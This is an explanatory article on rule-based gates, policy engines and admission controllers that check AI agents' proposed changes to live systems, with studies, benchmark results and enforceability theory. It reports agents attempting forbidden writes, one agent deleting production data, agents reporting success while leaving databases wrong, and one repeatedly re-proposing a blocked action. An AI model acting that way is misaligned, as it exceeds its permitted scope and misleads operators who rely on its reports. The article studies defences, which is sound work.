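# Rule-based gating of machine-learning automation on live systems

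## Control planes, learned components and the gate between them

Rule-based gating applies fixed checks to changes that a machine-learning system proposes for a running computer service, before those changes take effect. The checks are ordinary code that takes the proposal and the recorded state of the service, then allows the change, blocks it, alters it or hands it to a person. The same inputs always produce the same decision. Engineers call such code a policy engine, an admission controller, a guardrail or a gate.

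Gates protect the control plane, the part of a system that changes how the rest runs by managing configuration, capacity, routing, access rights, and the creation and deletion of resources. The term comes from network routers, where the data plane moves packets and the control plane sets the routes they follow. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* applies the distinction to Amazon's cloud services. Reading a block from a storage volume is data-plane work, while creating or deleting the volume is control-plane work. The control plane is also more complex, so AWS expects it to fail more often than the data plane. For example, launching a virtual machine requires finding a physical host with room, allocating network interfaces, preparing a disk, issuing credentials and adding firewall rules.

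A wrong write to a control plane also spreads, because a control plane exists to distribute decisions to many machines. The developer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes Google's account of its outage of 12 June 2025. Two weeks earlier, Google had added code for extra quota checks to Service Control, a component that checks requests against stored policies. Google released the code region by region, but this didn't reveal the fault because no policy yet triggered the faulty part. Then a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database. Unlike the code, the policy was not released in stages. The database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control went into a crash loop in every region.

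Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). A change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows. That query builds a file of input features for the machine-learning model that scores visitors as bots or humans, and Cloudflare sends the file to its whole network every few minutes. The software that reads the file had a hard limit of 200 features and normally used about 60. The duplicates pushed the file over the limit, the software crashed, and core traffic failed for about three hours.

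Neither bad write came from a model, although Cloudflare's file was meant as input to one. People had good reason to check control-plane writes before any AI made them, and one of Cloudflare's remedies was to treat its own generated configuration files with the same caution as files from users. Machine learning adds a new source of writes, and nobody can work out its next output by reading its code.

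That source comes in two kinds. One is the numerical controller, which reads measurements and returns a number or a choice from a short list. An autoscaler reads request rates and sets the number of servers, a cooling controller reads temperatures and sets fan speeds, and a placement model chooses the machine for a new job. An engineer can write down the full range of outputs beforehand (between 3 and 200 servers, for example). The sequence of outputs is harder to foresee, because each one changes the measurements that the controller reads next.

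Language-model agents can take a far wider range of actions. A language model produces text, and software around it turns some of that text into calls to operations tools. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes prototypes that managed virtual machines through a Python library, a command line, the web portal, and Terraform, a tool that takes a description of the wanted infrastructure and makes the calls needed to create it. The prototypes ran on models of the GPT-4 generation, so their success rates (33% to 100%, depending on tool and task) are out of date, but two observations hold up better. First, all four routes end in calls to the same underlying interface, so a single gate there can cover all of them. Second, a request that looks minor can require a drastic action. Switching a machine from the "standard" type to the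 "spot" type means destroying it and building another, yet in Terraform the change is an edit to a single attribute. A gate that examined only the wording of the request would miss the deletion.

### Predictable, explainable, auditable

People often confuse three properties when they describe what a gate provides. Predictability means the same proposal in the same state gets the same verdict. Explainability means someone can give a reason for the verdict. Auditability means a third party can check that reason later.

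Repeatable verdicts, usable reasons and auditability can each occur without the others. A neural network with frozen weights and no randomness returns the same verdict every time for the same input, but gives no usable reason. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, sends some of the agent's actions to a model-based reviewer. It ran identical cases repeatedly to check the reviewer for "flapping", such as six allows and four blocks on one case. A reviewer of this kind can give a fluent reason on all ten runs, even when its verdicts conflict. A gate that displays "volume in use" but stores nothing gives the operator a reason without leaving a record for an auditor.

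A little notation shows how far each property extends. Write $a$ for the proposed action with its arguments, $s$ for the recorded state and $r$ for the version of the rules. The gate computes

$$v = g(a, s, r),$$

where $v$ is the verdict. Predictability is the statement that $g$ is a function: fix the three inputs and the output is fixed too. The agent is another matter. Its proposal is in general a draw from a probability distribution, $a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o)$, where $o$ stands for whatever the agent has observed.

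So only the gate is predictable. If every write has to pass through it and the recorded state is accurate, no action outside the set $\{a : g(a,s,r) = \text{allow}\}$ takes effect, but any action inside the set can. Two identical incidents may end in two different permitted changes, or in one change and one long investigation. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a design with the same limit, in which deterministic code validates and runs each request. The paper presents explicit, testable rules as the benefit and says that they do not guarantee that the agent selected the correct operation.

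Explainability also comes from the gate, which can report the rule and the fact behind each verdict. This explains why the deletion went through, but not why the agent proposed it. The agent will usually give its own explanation, but a model's explanation of a choice may not describe what produced that choice.

Auditability has the widest scope, because every write in the system passes through the gate, which can record who requested it, what changed and which facts the verdict was based on. An auditor can feed the stored inputs back into $g$ and check whether the verdict is the same. The auditor can't check the agent's proposal this way, because running the agent again may produce a different one.

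### One action, from observation to record

Google has published one of the fuller descriptions of such a path. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google's site reliability engineers (who keep its services running) let an agent, AI Operator, respond to production alerts. One of its examples is draining a cell, which means removing one group of machines from the load balancer so that traffic goes elsewhere.

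When an alert fires, AI Operator first reads logs, the state of production and dependent jobs. This evidence should be current and concern the right machines. AI Operator then proposes an action by sending a structured request to a separate service, Actus, rather than running a script itself. Actus fills in the missing parameters and turns the request into a concrete plan, which should specify one action and one target in a form that code can examine.

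At the gate, Actus checks that the action belongs to an open incident and looks for other actions already under way. For a drain, the rules also require enough spare capacity and compliance with global rate limits. The verdict is meant to follow from the rules and the system's state regardless of who requests the action, and Google applies the same checks to people and agents. However, Actus also sends a request to a human when it detects "an elevated risk score", and the paper does not explain how Google computes the score. If a model computes it, this part of the verdict is only as repeatable as the model's output.

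Google requires every interface that agents use to support a dry run, which processes a change and shows its predicted effect without applying the change. The real run is meant to do what the dry run showed. In Google's design, the dry run is one of the gate's checks, so the gate can evaluate the predicted effect as well as the request.

When a change is written to the live system, it is supposed to be the same change the gate examined, and the facts behind the gate's decision are supposed to still hold. Designers protect the first condition by tying each approval to the exact contents of the change. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference architecture for agents on Kubernetes (widely used software for running programs across many machines), binds each human approval to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tool and its arguments, and lets the approval expire. The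 second condition is harder to protect. In the AWS outage of October 2025, an automated process applied an old plan because its check was out of date.

The record comes last and is meant to be complete, unaltered and attributable. Google gives agents separate identities from people, so that log entries show whether an agent or a person acted, and it stores every execution trace of AI Operator. Google reports that it has handled thousands of incidents this way, but it does not publish how often the checks stopped an action or how often they stopped a good one.

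### The unused volume

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its cloud bill. The agent lists the account's storage volumes, which are virtual disks that exist, and cost money, whether or not they are attached to a machine. One 500-gigabyte volume has no machine attached and has had no reads or writes for thirty days. The agent concludes that nothing uses it and proposes to delete it.

The deletion is safe if all of the following hold:

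- The identifier in the delete call belongs to the volume that the agent examined, in an account and environment that the task covers.
- No machine has the volume attached.
- Nothing will need to attach it later: no machine template, scheduled job, recovery plan or infrastructure code refers to it.
- Either nobody needs the data, or a working copy exists that will survive the deletion of the volume.
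- No retention rule or legal hold covers the data.
- Someone with authority over the volume permits its deletion.
- Each of these facts is still true at the moment the deletion takes effect.

The agent's evidence establishes the second fact as of the time the agent looked, but it bears only weakly on the third and fourth. A disk kept for a quarterly accounting run or for disaster recovery would look the same after thirty idle days. An agent has already destroyed a company's production data, in the PocketOS deletion.

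### How much write authority agents get

Published research contains little evidence of such gating on live systems. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on agents in network and cloud operations up to August 2026. It defines each level of autonomy by the read-only and write tools an agent may use and the gates it cannot bypass. The review found 13 operational systems with a direct evaluation. One is a read-only assistant, seven diagnose problems with tools, and five can propose changes or carry out limited ones. Four of those five ran in controlled settings such as testbeds. No evaluation covered the complete chain of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback. The review adds that companies describe some of their agents only in engineering reports or not at all, so the count is a poor guide to what is in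 use.

Practitioners' accounts from 2025 are consistent with this. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use across many industries. Of the systems for which they had an answer, about 68% run about ten steps or fewer before a human intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. One team's reliability agent reads from production systems and files bug reports for engineers; at another, engineers carry out what the agent recommends. When agents can make changes, some teams confine the work to a sandbox and apply rule-based checks before anything reaches production. Others hide the production system behind a narrower interface, or give the agent the same access rights as its user. The respondents skew towards the researchers' professional networks, and the data end in November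 2025, so the findings may already be out of date.

Vendors' surveys report more autonomy. In F5's *Your next SRE might be a machine* (2026), 66% of organisations let AI adjust policies and configurations automatically. In Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026*, 72% use agents for IT operations and software delivery, though Dynatrace also reports that a human verifies 69% of agentic decisions. Both companies sell products for running or monitoring such systems. The surveys also measure something different from Pan and colleagues, who count steps within individual agents. An organisation with a single learned autoscaler could plausibly answer yes to F5, so the 66% figure is weak evidence that organisations let agents delete things.

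Usage data avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that run on the company's Claude models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, looked irreversible. The data also have limitations. Claude classified the calls, nearly half of them were software engineering, and Anthropic often cannot tell a real action from a simulated one.

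Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, may be more relevant to gating. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is reasonable for code that someone can revert, but interrupting doesn't help if the agent has already deleted a volume.

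Some people do not know what authority their agent has. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) reports answers on this question from only ten respondents in one software organisation, so the evidence is anecdotal. Four were unsure, three said the agent needed approval to act, two said it could not act, and one said it could act unsupervised.

The most common limits are run-time approval and a scope set in advance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found run-time approval in 15 production systems, most of which prompt for every command or call. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Google has a human accept AI Operator's suggestions for critical operations and lets the agent act alone on minor incidents.

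*Containing the Autonomous Operator* sets an agent's permissions by environment and type of action. It allows reads everywhere. It allows changes automatically in development but requires approval for them in production. Deletions require approval in development and are denied in production. Under that rule, the agent in the volume example could at most open a request for a person to review. The rule is trivial to evaluate, but it blocks safe deletions in production along with unsafe ones.

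## How a deterministic gate decides

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate in one line:

$$g(\text{tool name},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}.$$

The tool name and arguments are the proposed action $a$, the database supplies the state $s$, and the rule version $r$ is the version of the gate's code. The function may not call a model, which keeps its verdicts predictable. It also may not write anything, so checking an action can't change the system. If the gate rejects a call, the tool never runs, and the agent receives a message with the reason and can try something else. If the gate allows the call, the tool runs it unchanged.

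A deterministic gate may not call a model, which rules out many of the systems people call guardrails. *PolicyGuard* (2026), for example, puts a second language model where the gate would be, and that model blocks or allows each write based on the dialogue.

Some systems apply deterministic rules to scores that may vary. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes a rule on Amazon's agent platform that gets a score between 0 and 1 from a content-screening service and compares it with a threshold. The same input could therefore get a different decision if its score changed enough to cross the threshold.

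### Order, defaults and verdicts

A working gate contains many rules, so it needs a way to combine them. Reddy and colleagues run theirs in a fixed sequence, and the first rule that rejects ends the evaluation and supplies the reason. The order can't change whether the action goes through, because

$$g(a,s) = \text{allow} \iff g_i(a,s) = \text{allow for every rule } i,$$

and that condition doesn't depend on how anyone lists the rules. Order only changes the reason. An agent whose proposal breaks two rules hears about one of them, fixes it, and then runs into the other. A gate that evaluates every rule and returns all the violations avoids this.

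The order in which rules run matters once they can alter an action. Suppose one rule caps a request at 50 servers and another adds 10% as a reserve. A request for 60 servers becomes 55 if the cap runs first, which exceeds the cap, and 50 if the cap runs last.

The designer also has to choose what happens when no rule applies. In Reddy and colleagues' gate, a call that no rule rejects goes ahead (default allow). Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon developed for access rules, uses default deny. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, and otherwise denies it.

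If someone adds a new tool and forgets to write rules for it, the agent can use it without limits under default allow but can't use it at all under default deny. Default allow then produces missed violations, which may go unnoticed for a long time, while default deny produces false blocks, which people usually report the same day. That's a good reason to use default deny for writes, even in a system that allows all reads.

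A default can also fail because of how a policy language handles unmatched conditions, missing input or errors. In Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine, a rule is "undefined" rather than false when its conditions do not match or an input field is missing. Policy authors can add `default allow := false` to turn an undefined result into a refusal. Cedar ignores any rule that hits an error during evaluation. This is safe for a permit rule, but ignoring a forbid rule removes a prohibition.

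Many gates can do more than allow or reject an action. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* lets an administrator choose whether a failed check denies the request, lets it through with a warning to the caller, or lets it through and records the failure in the audit log. With audit mode, the administrator can try out a new rule and count what it would have blocked before enforcing it. Kubernetes also has a separate policy type that alters requests, and DevOpsCube's *How to Implement Native Admission Policies in Kubernetes* dates its stable release to version 1.36. Other gates hand some actions to a person, whose answer may not be repeatable even though the decision to escalate is.

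### Rules for deleting the volume

The conditions for safely deleting the idle 500-gigabyte volume translate into one permit rule and four block rules:

```
permit delete_volume
    when volume.account is in task.accounts
     and volume.owner is in task.approved_by

block "attached"    when volume.attached_to is not empty
block "referenced"  when a template, job or recovery plan lists volume.id
block "no copy"     when no snapshot is complete,
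                         newer than volume.last_write,
                         and set to survive the deletion
block "retention"   when volume.legal_hold
                      or now < volume.retain_until

verdict: ALLOW if a permit matches and no block matches
         otherwise BLOCK, with every matching reason
```

Suppose the agent proposes to delete two volumes. Neither is attached to a machine, and both have been idle for thirty days, so the agent has the same evidence for deleting each.

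| Recorded fact | Volume A | Volume B |
|---|---|---|
| Account in scope, owner approved | yes | yes |
| Attached to a machine | no | no |
| Listed by a template, job or plan | no | yes, a quarterly accounting job |
| Snapshot newer than the last write | yes | no |
| Legal hold or retention date | none | none |
| Verdict | ALLOW | BLOCK: "referenced", "no copy" |

The gate separates the two because it looks up facts that the agent did not consider, but it can only use recorded facts. No database stores whether anyone still needs the data, so the rule checks whether a copy exists instead. If the accounting team never registered its job, the gate would miss the reference. The rules also use the current time, so the decision record has to include `now` for an auditor to reproduce the verdict. The verdict applies only to the state that the gate read, which may change before the deletion runs.

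*OpenKedge* (2026) simulated a similar case, in which an agent proposed to terminate a virtual machine that it had inferred was unused. The request was well formed, but the policy engine checked it against a live map of the account's resources, found that other components depended on the machine, and rejected the request. The simulation demonstrates the mechanism, but we can't infer from it how often such a lookup would save a real machine.

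### Languages for writing the rules

Many programmers write these checks directly into an application. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) list three problems with that approach. The checks are easy to get wrong, an auditor has to read the application's code to find them, and changing a rule means changing the application. The alternative, "policy as code", keeps the rules in separate files, written in a language designed for them, and the application calls an engine to get a decision.

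Open Policy Agent is the most general of these engines. The calling software sends it structured data, and the engine evaluates rules written in its language, Rego, against that data and any other data loaded into it. The answer can be a yes or no, a list of violations, or any other structure, which is flexible enough for all the volume rules. The engine only returns a decision, and the calling software has to carry it out.

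Cedar is a more limited language, which lets it offer stronger guarantees. Each request specifies who is acting, the action, the resource and some context. The language has no general loops or side effects, so evaluation always ends and the order of the rules makes no difference. These limits also let a solver analyse the rules mathematically. In Cutler and colleagues' example, a to-do application lets all users see their own lists and all except interns create them. A programmer rewrites the rules and accidentally stops interns from seeing their lists too. When the solver checks whether the old and new rules are equivalent, it returns a specific request by an intern that the old rules allowed and the new ones deny. Such checks took 75 milliseconds on average. Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, also measured Cedar as 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three sample applications.

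AWS now applies Cedar to agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks each one against the stored rules. The rules can refer to the call's arguments. A sample in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a refund only if the user is "John" and the amount is under $500. By default, the gateway blocks every tool call that goes through it, but it doesn't block calls that bypass it.

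Kubernetes runs its checks inside the control plane. The standard example is `object.spec.replicas <= 5`, which rejects any request to run more than five copies of a program. An administrator can attach different limits to the same rule, such as 3 copies in test and 100 elsewhere. A request must pass every check that applies to it. This kind of rule suits a learned autoscaler, whose output is a single number.

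Deletions are harder to gate in Kubernetes. The documentation's example covers only creations and updates, so a rule copied from it would never run on a deletion. In a delete request, the field for the new object is empty, so the rule has to read the existing object from another field. The rule also can't search the rest of the cluster, so another program would have to write the reference onto the volume's record before Kubernetes could enforce the "referenced" rule.

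In *AGENTSPEC*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) present a language for writing rules for language-model agents. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as the agent being about to transfer money. If all the conditions hold (for example, the recipient is not a family member), the enforcement can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a preset action, or have a language model reconsider the plan. A rule that uses the last option doesn't meet the strict definition of a gate, because its outcome depends on a model. If no rule triggers, the action goes ahead.

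### AgentSpec on code, robots and cars

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. For an agent that writes and runs code, they used 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 types of risk, and wrote 25 rules from the descriptions of those risks. The agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The paper's headline figure is over 90%, and much of the difference comes from two types of risk where the agent's code didn't contain the intended bug, so there was nothing to flag. Without those two types, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%.

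The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, which makes 83% of the flags correct. All 58 came from four categories in which every flag was wrong, and 24 of them were flagged for unsafe deserialization, which means rebuilding objects from untrusted stored bytes. The researchers judged none of the flagged programs in the other 18 categories harmless. All the instructions were risky to begin with, so the test doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

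The household robot test of AgentSpec included both hazardous and safe tasks. Without AgentSpec, the agent carried out 0% to 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With it, the rate was 0% for all ten types, while the completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A single rule handled 96 of the 250 hazardous scenarios by stopping the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet. For self-driving software, the rules produced lawful driving in every run, but the test covered only eight scenarios, and the rules and scenarios came from the same earlier project.

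Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while a typical run of the agent took 10 to 25 seconds.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code. Some were too narrow, protecting only the configuration files named in the examples, and some were too broad, like one that banned the robot from pouring anything. The robot results are hard to interpret because the paper gives 95.56% both as the rules' precision and as the share of risky cases they stopped, but also reports a recall of 70.96%. Recall is the share of risky cases stopped, so one of those labels must be wrong.

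### The airline experiment

A gate can make an agent safer but less useful, as the robot's safe tasks suggest. Reddy and colleagues looked for a setting where blocking actions would help the agent finish its work. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy and uses tools to read and change a database. PolicyGuard counts 24 tasks where the agent must refuse a request and 26 where it must make a change. To pass a task, the agent must leave the database in the correct final state and meet some written criteria (*PolicyGuide*, 2026).

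*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that 78% of its first agent's failures were silent: the database ended up wrong, but no tool reported an error. That agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. Silent failures were possible because the tools didn't enforce the whole policy. The cancellation tool may check only that a reservation exists before marking it cancelled. The policy also sets conditions on the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip, but these appear only in a document that the agent is told to follow. According to the paper, that document warns twice that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules. If the agent overlooks one, the tool cancels the reservation anyway and the agent reports success. Running the agent again wouldn't help an operator much, because the operator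 couldn't tell from the log which runs had failed.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates, each a short Python function that reads the database before a write:

- Block a cancellation unless the reservation meets the policy's conditions.
- Block a baggage change that charges the wrong price or removes bags against policy.
- Block any change to the number of passengers.
- Block a write to any record that the agent has not read in the current session.

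They ran all 50 tasks five times with the gates and five times without. They then repeated the experiment with 15 new random seeds, tried a stronger model, and ran two controls in settings where they expected gates to add little.

| Test | Without gates | With gates | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o mini | 74/250 (29.6%) | 105/250 (42.0%) | +12.4 |
| Airline, GPT-4o mini, new seeds | 231/750 (30.8%) | 323/750 (43.1%) | +12.3 |
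| Airline, GPT-5.2 | 153/250 (61.2%) | 179/250 (71.6%) | +10.4 |
| Retail, eight tasks | 40/64 (62.5%) | 37/64 (57.8%) | −4.7 |
| BFCL, 200 entries | 52.5% | 51.0% | −1.5 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 4.0 to 21.2 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain even though the replication found almost the same gain. Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, as expected if the gates caused it. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a change small enough to be chance. The agent also became more consistent, passing 26% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 8%.

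The gates helped most clearly when the customer lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Gated agents passed this task in 16 of 16 attempts across several configurations, while agents without gates passed at most 1 of 16. The gate reads the reservation from the database, so the customer's story doesn't affect its decision. But an agent can still fail the task after a correct block. In another task, the agent kept proposing the forbidden action and failed all five times.

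The evidence for GPT-5.2 is weaker because Reddy and colleagues did not replicate that run, and its interval is wide, from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates still fired in 43 of 250 runs, so this stronger model also attempted forbidden writes. On three tasks where the gates fired, the model did worse than it did without them.

In the retail control, the tools already check many of the rules and return an error when the agent breaks one. The gates mostly repeated those checks, and a bug in one gate blocked corrected retries that the tool would have accepted. The other control, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), tests whether models call functions correctly. Most errors there are wrong sequences of calls, and the gate never fired.

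Neither the experiment nor its replication tested whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have worked as well. Part of the gain may come from the rejection messages, because they explain what the agent did wrong. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on only one set of tasks. The replication used the same tasks with different random seeds.

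All of this evidence comes from customer service, so applying the result to infrastructure is an inference. It seems reasonable where the same conditions hold: the action is a structured call, the rule depends only on the arguments and recorded state, the tool doesn't enforce the rule itself, and agents do break it. The volume example meets these conditions only in part. A cloud provider's interface may already refuse to delete an attached volume, in which case the "attached" rule adds nothing. The interface probably has no record of the quarterly accounting job, so the "referenced" rule could matter a great deal. The gain depends as much on how often infrastructure agents propose such deletions, which is unknown, as on the rule.

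*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) provides the closest evidence from infrastructure. It places deterministic checks between a planner and a live four-machine Kubernetes cluster. The planner can propose only four types of action, and the checks cover permitted actions, resource limits, approvals and the number of simultaneous interventions. When the researchers deployed a faulty program version, the system selected a rollback in all ten runs, whereas Kubernetes' standard autoscaler either made more copies of the faulty version or did nothing. This is a good result for the planner, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because the experiment compared the system with a different controller rather than with the same planner running unchecked.

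### Auditing one rule at a time

Reddy and colleagues also checked each rule separately by comparing every write it blocked with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a block as true if the reference solution avoided the write and false if it made the same write. Precision is the share of blocks that were true. They included a fifth rule, on basic-economy fares, that was not in the main set.

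| Rule | Blocks | False blocks | Precision | Change in success if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation conditions | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before write | 90 | 20 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 40 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 3 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 |

The five rules made 320 blocks in total, and 80% of them were correct. An operator who saw only these combined figures would probably keep all five rules, including the baggage rule, which was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks.

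The paper does not explain why these two rules differ so much, but the reason may be that the baggage rule requires a calculation. It has to work out a price from the cabin, the customer's membership level and the number of bags, whereas whether a passenger may cancel is a yes-or-no question about facts in the database. If the calculation is slightly off, the baggage rule rejects correct requests, and because it is deterministic, it rejects them again on every retry.

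The 100% figure also needs some caution because the 161 blocks aren't independent. They come from repeated runs of the same 50 tasks, and an agent can hit the same rule several times in one run. If the blocks were independent, a perfect record would put the true rate of false blocks below about 2% with 95% confidence. Precision also leaves out missed violations, so a rule that blocked one obvious case and let a hundred others through would still score 100%.

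Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the 12.4-point gain in success to the cancellation rule, but the last column shows that removing it lowered success by only 2 points. Removing any of the other rules raised success, even though one of them, the passenger rule, made no false blocks. These differences are small and reported without confidence intervals, so some may be noise. The counts of true blocks support the attribution better, since the cancellation rule made 161 of the 257.

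Two papers test rules before deployment to catch bad ones. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a model converted the same airline policy into 16 rules, which gave the expected answer on 32 of 33 hand-written test cases. *NOMOS* (2026) checks each rule against successful past runs of an ungated agent and counts the calls the rule would have refused. One airline rule, which requires the customer's confirmation before a booking, would have refused 5 of 6 booking calls. NOMOS flags a rule only if it would have refused at least 90% of such calls, so this one passed at 83%. Six calls is a very small sample, and an agent could recover by asking for confirmation, but the case shows how strongly the choice of threshold affects which rules pass.

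*LEANGUARD* (2026), which encodes the benchmark's policies as 45 rules for 43 tools, measures compliance and task completion separately. It also separately counts the calls blocked by two rules that are stricter than the written policy. A gate that applies these rules correctly can still block something the company allows.

A live system has no reference solution to compare with. To estimate a rule's precision there, an operator has to log its refusals under the rule's name and have someone who knows the service judge a sample of them.

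## Which rules a gate can enforce

A gate can't enforce some rules, however carefully they are written, because it has to decide before anyone can tell whether the agent will break them. It can enforce "never delete an attached volume", since the proposal itself shows the violation. But it can't enforce "every temporary firewall opening is eventually closed", because opening the firewall doesn't break the rule, and if the agent never closes it, the gate receives no proposal to reject.

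Computer scientists call the volume rule a safety property, which is a narrower term than "safe" in everyday speech. A rule is a safety property if every violation becomes visible at some finite point, after which no later action can repair it. Write $P$ for the set of action sequences that the rule permits, $x$ for an infinite sequence and $x_{\le n}$ for its first $n$ actions. Then

$$x \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists n\ \forall y:\ x_{\le n}\,y \notin P,$$

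where $y$ is any continuation. Once the agent has deleted an attached volume, no continuation makes the sequence acceptable.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that watches a program's steps and can only stop the program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that no later step can repair once they are broken. The monitor has no information about future steps, so it must stop the program as soon as the steps so far break the rule, because the program might end there. If a later step could repair the violation, the monitor might stop a program that would have gone on to comply. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. To enforce this rule, the monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file yet.

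A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. "Nobody waits forever for a resource" is not a safety property, since any finite wait might end at the next step. Adding a maximum wait in seconds makes it one, because the violation becomes visible when the limit passes. But a monitor cannot enforce that limit, because it can only stop the program, and time keeps passing after the program stops.

### Payments without confirmations

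A standard example of an unenforceable rule is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", which Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies to language-model agents. If the gate allows a proposed payment and the agent never proposes a confirmation, the agent has broken the rule and the money is gone. If the gate blocks the payment, it may have blocked an agent that would have confirmed it. Waiting doesn't help, because even after a thousand steps the confirmation could come at the next one.

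The firewall rule has the same structure. Suppose an agent opens a port to debug a machine and should close it afterwards. A gate can block the agent from opening the port, but it can't make the agent propose closing it. Requiring the agent to close the port within an hour makes a violation visible at minute 60, but a gate that runs only when it receives a proposal will do nothing then if the agent has stalled.

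Designers can enforce a stricter rule instead. The gate could let the agent open a port only if the request includes an expiry time of at most an hour, and rely on the firewall to close the port at that time. Or, once a port is open, the gate could block every action the agent proposes except closing it. Schneider describes a similar rule, under which a seller who has been paid may do nothing except deliver the service. The seller can still stop work altogether, so the rule doesn't guarantee delivery. A stricter rule may also forbid acceptable actions, such as restarting the machine while the port is open.

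*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can hold actions back and insert them later. It can enforce the payment rule. When the program issues a payment, the monitor reports to the program that the payment went through, but holds it in a buffer and releases it only when the confirmation arrives. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

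This works only if the action can wait. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't hold back an email and report it as sent if the program's next step depends on the reply. Many infrastructure actions have this problem. The agent can't debug a machine through a port that has been reported as open but is still closed, and it can't configure a new server without the server's real address.

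Overlapping actions can be a problem for a monitor even when it can delay them. Suppose the agent opens port 1, opens port 2, closes port 1, opens port 3, closes port 2, and so on forever. It eventually closes every port, so the sequence obeys the rule. But after the first action at least one port is always open, so the monitor can never release all the actions it is holding without risking a violation.

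### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti and colleagues judge a monitor by two standards. A monitor is *sound* if everything that takes effect obeys the rule, which for a gate means no missed violations. It is *transparent* if it leaves behaviour that already obeys the rule unchanged, which means no false blocks as long as the agent keeps to the rule.

Either standard is easy to meet alone, since a gate that blocks everything is sound and one that allows everything is transparent. Denying every deletion in production is a milder form of blocking everything, and it is sound but not transparent.

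Ray proves which rules a deterministic gate can enforce while meeting both standards. The gate in the proof has a finite set of internal states, some registers that store values, and counters. It can also look up a fixed list of yes-or-no facts, which Ray assumes are always correct. Provided the rule permits at least one sequence, such a gate can enforce it if and only if

- the rule is a safety property, and
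- the gate's states, registers, counters and facts are enough to recognise which finite sequences are still acceptable.

One direction of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the sequence so far, blocks any proposal that would make the sequence unacceptable, and stays in the same state after a block.

Conversely, a sound and transparent gate can enforce only safety properties. If a rule isn't a safety property, it forbids some infinite sequence whose every finite beginning can be continued into a permitted one. Suppose an agent proposes that sequence one action at a time. At each step the agent might be following a permitted sequence, so a transparent gate has to allow the action. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden sequence, so it isn't sound.

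Neither adding randomness to the gate nor letting it replace one action with another gets around this. Replacement can still make a block less disruptive, for example by cutting a request for 60 servers to 50. Ray makes no claim about escalation to people who might decide wrongly.

The theorem also leaves out some things that matter on a live system. It assumes that blocking an action has no effect, even on the agent. The gate bases its decisions on the actions it has already let through, so the proof doesn't cover a volume that somebody attaches by another route.

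### Caps, revocations and counters that go down

Caps and revocations easily meet the theorem's requirements. Ray gives the examples of an assistant that may not pay any recipient more than a fixed amount per day, and one that may not send anything after the user revokes its access. For a cloud agent, the equivalents might be "create at most 100 servers per project per day" and "write nothing after an operator withdraws permission".

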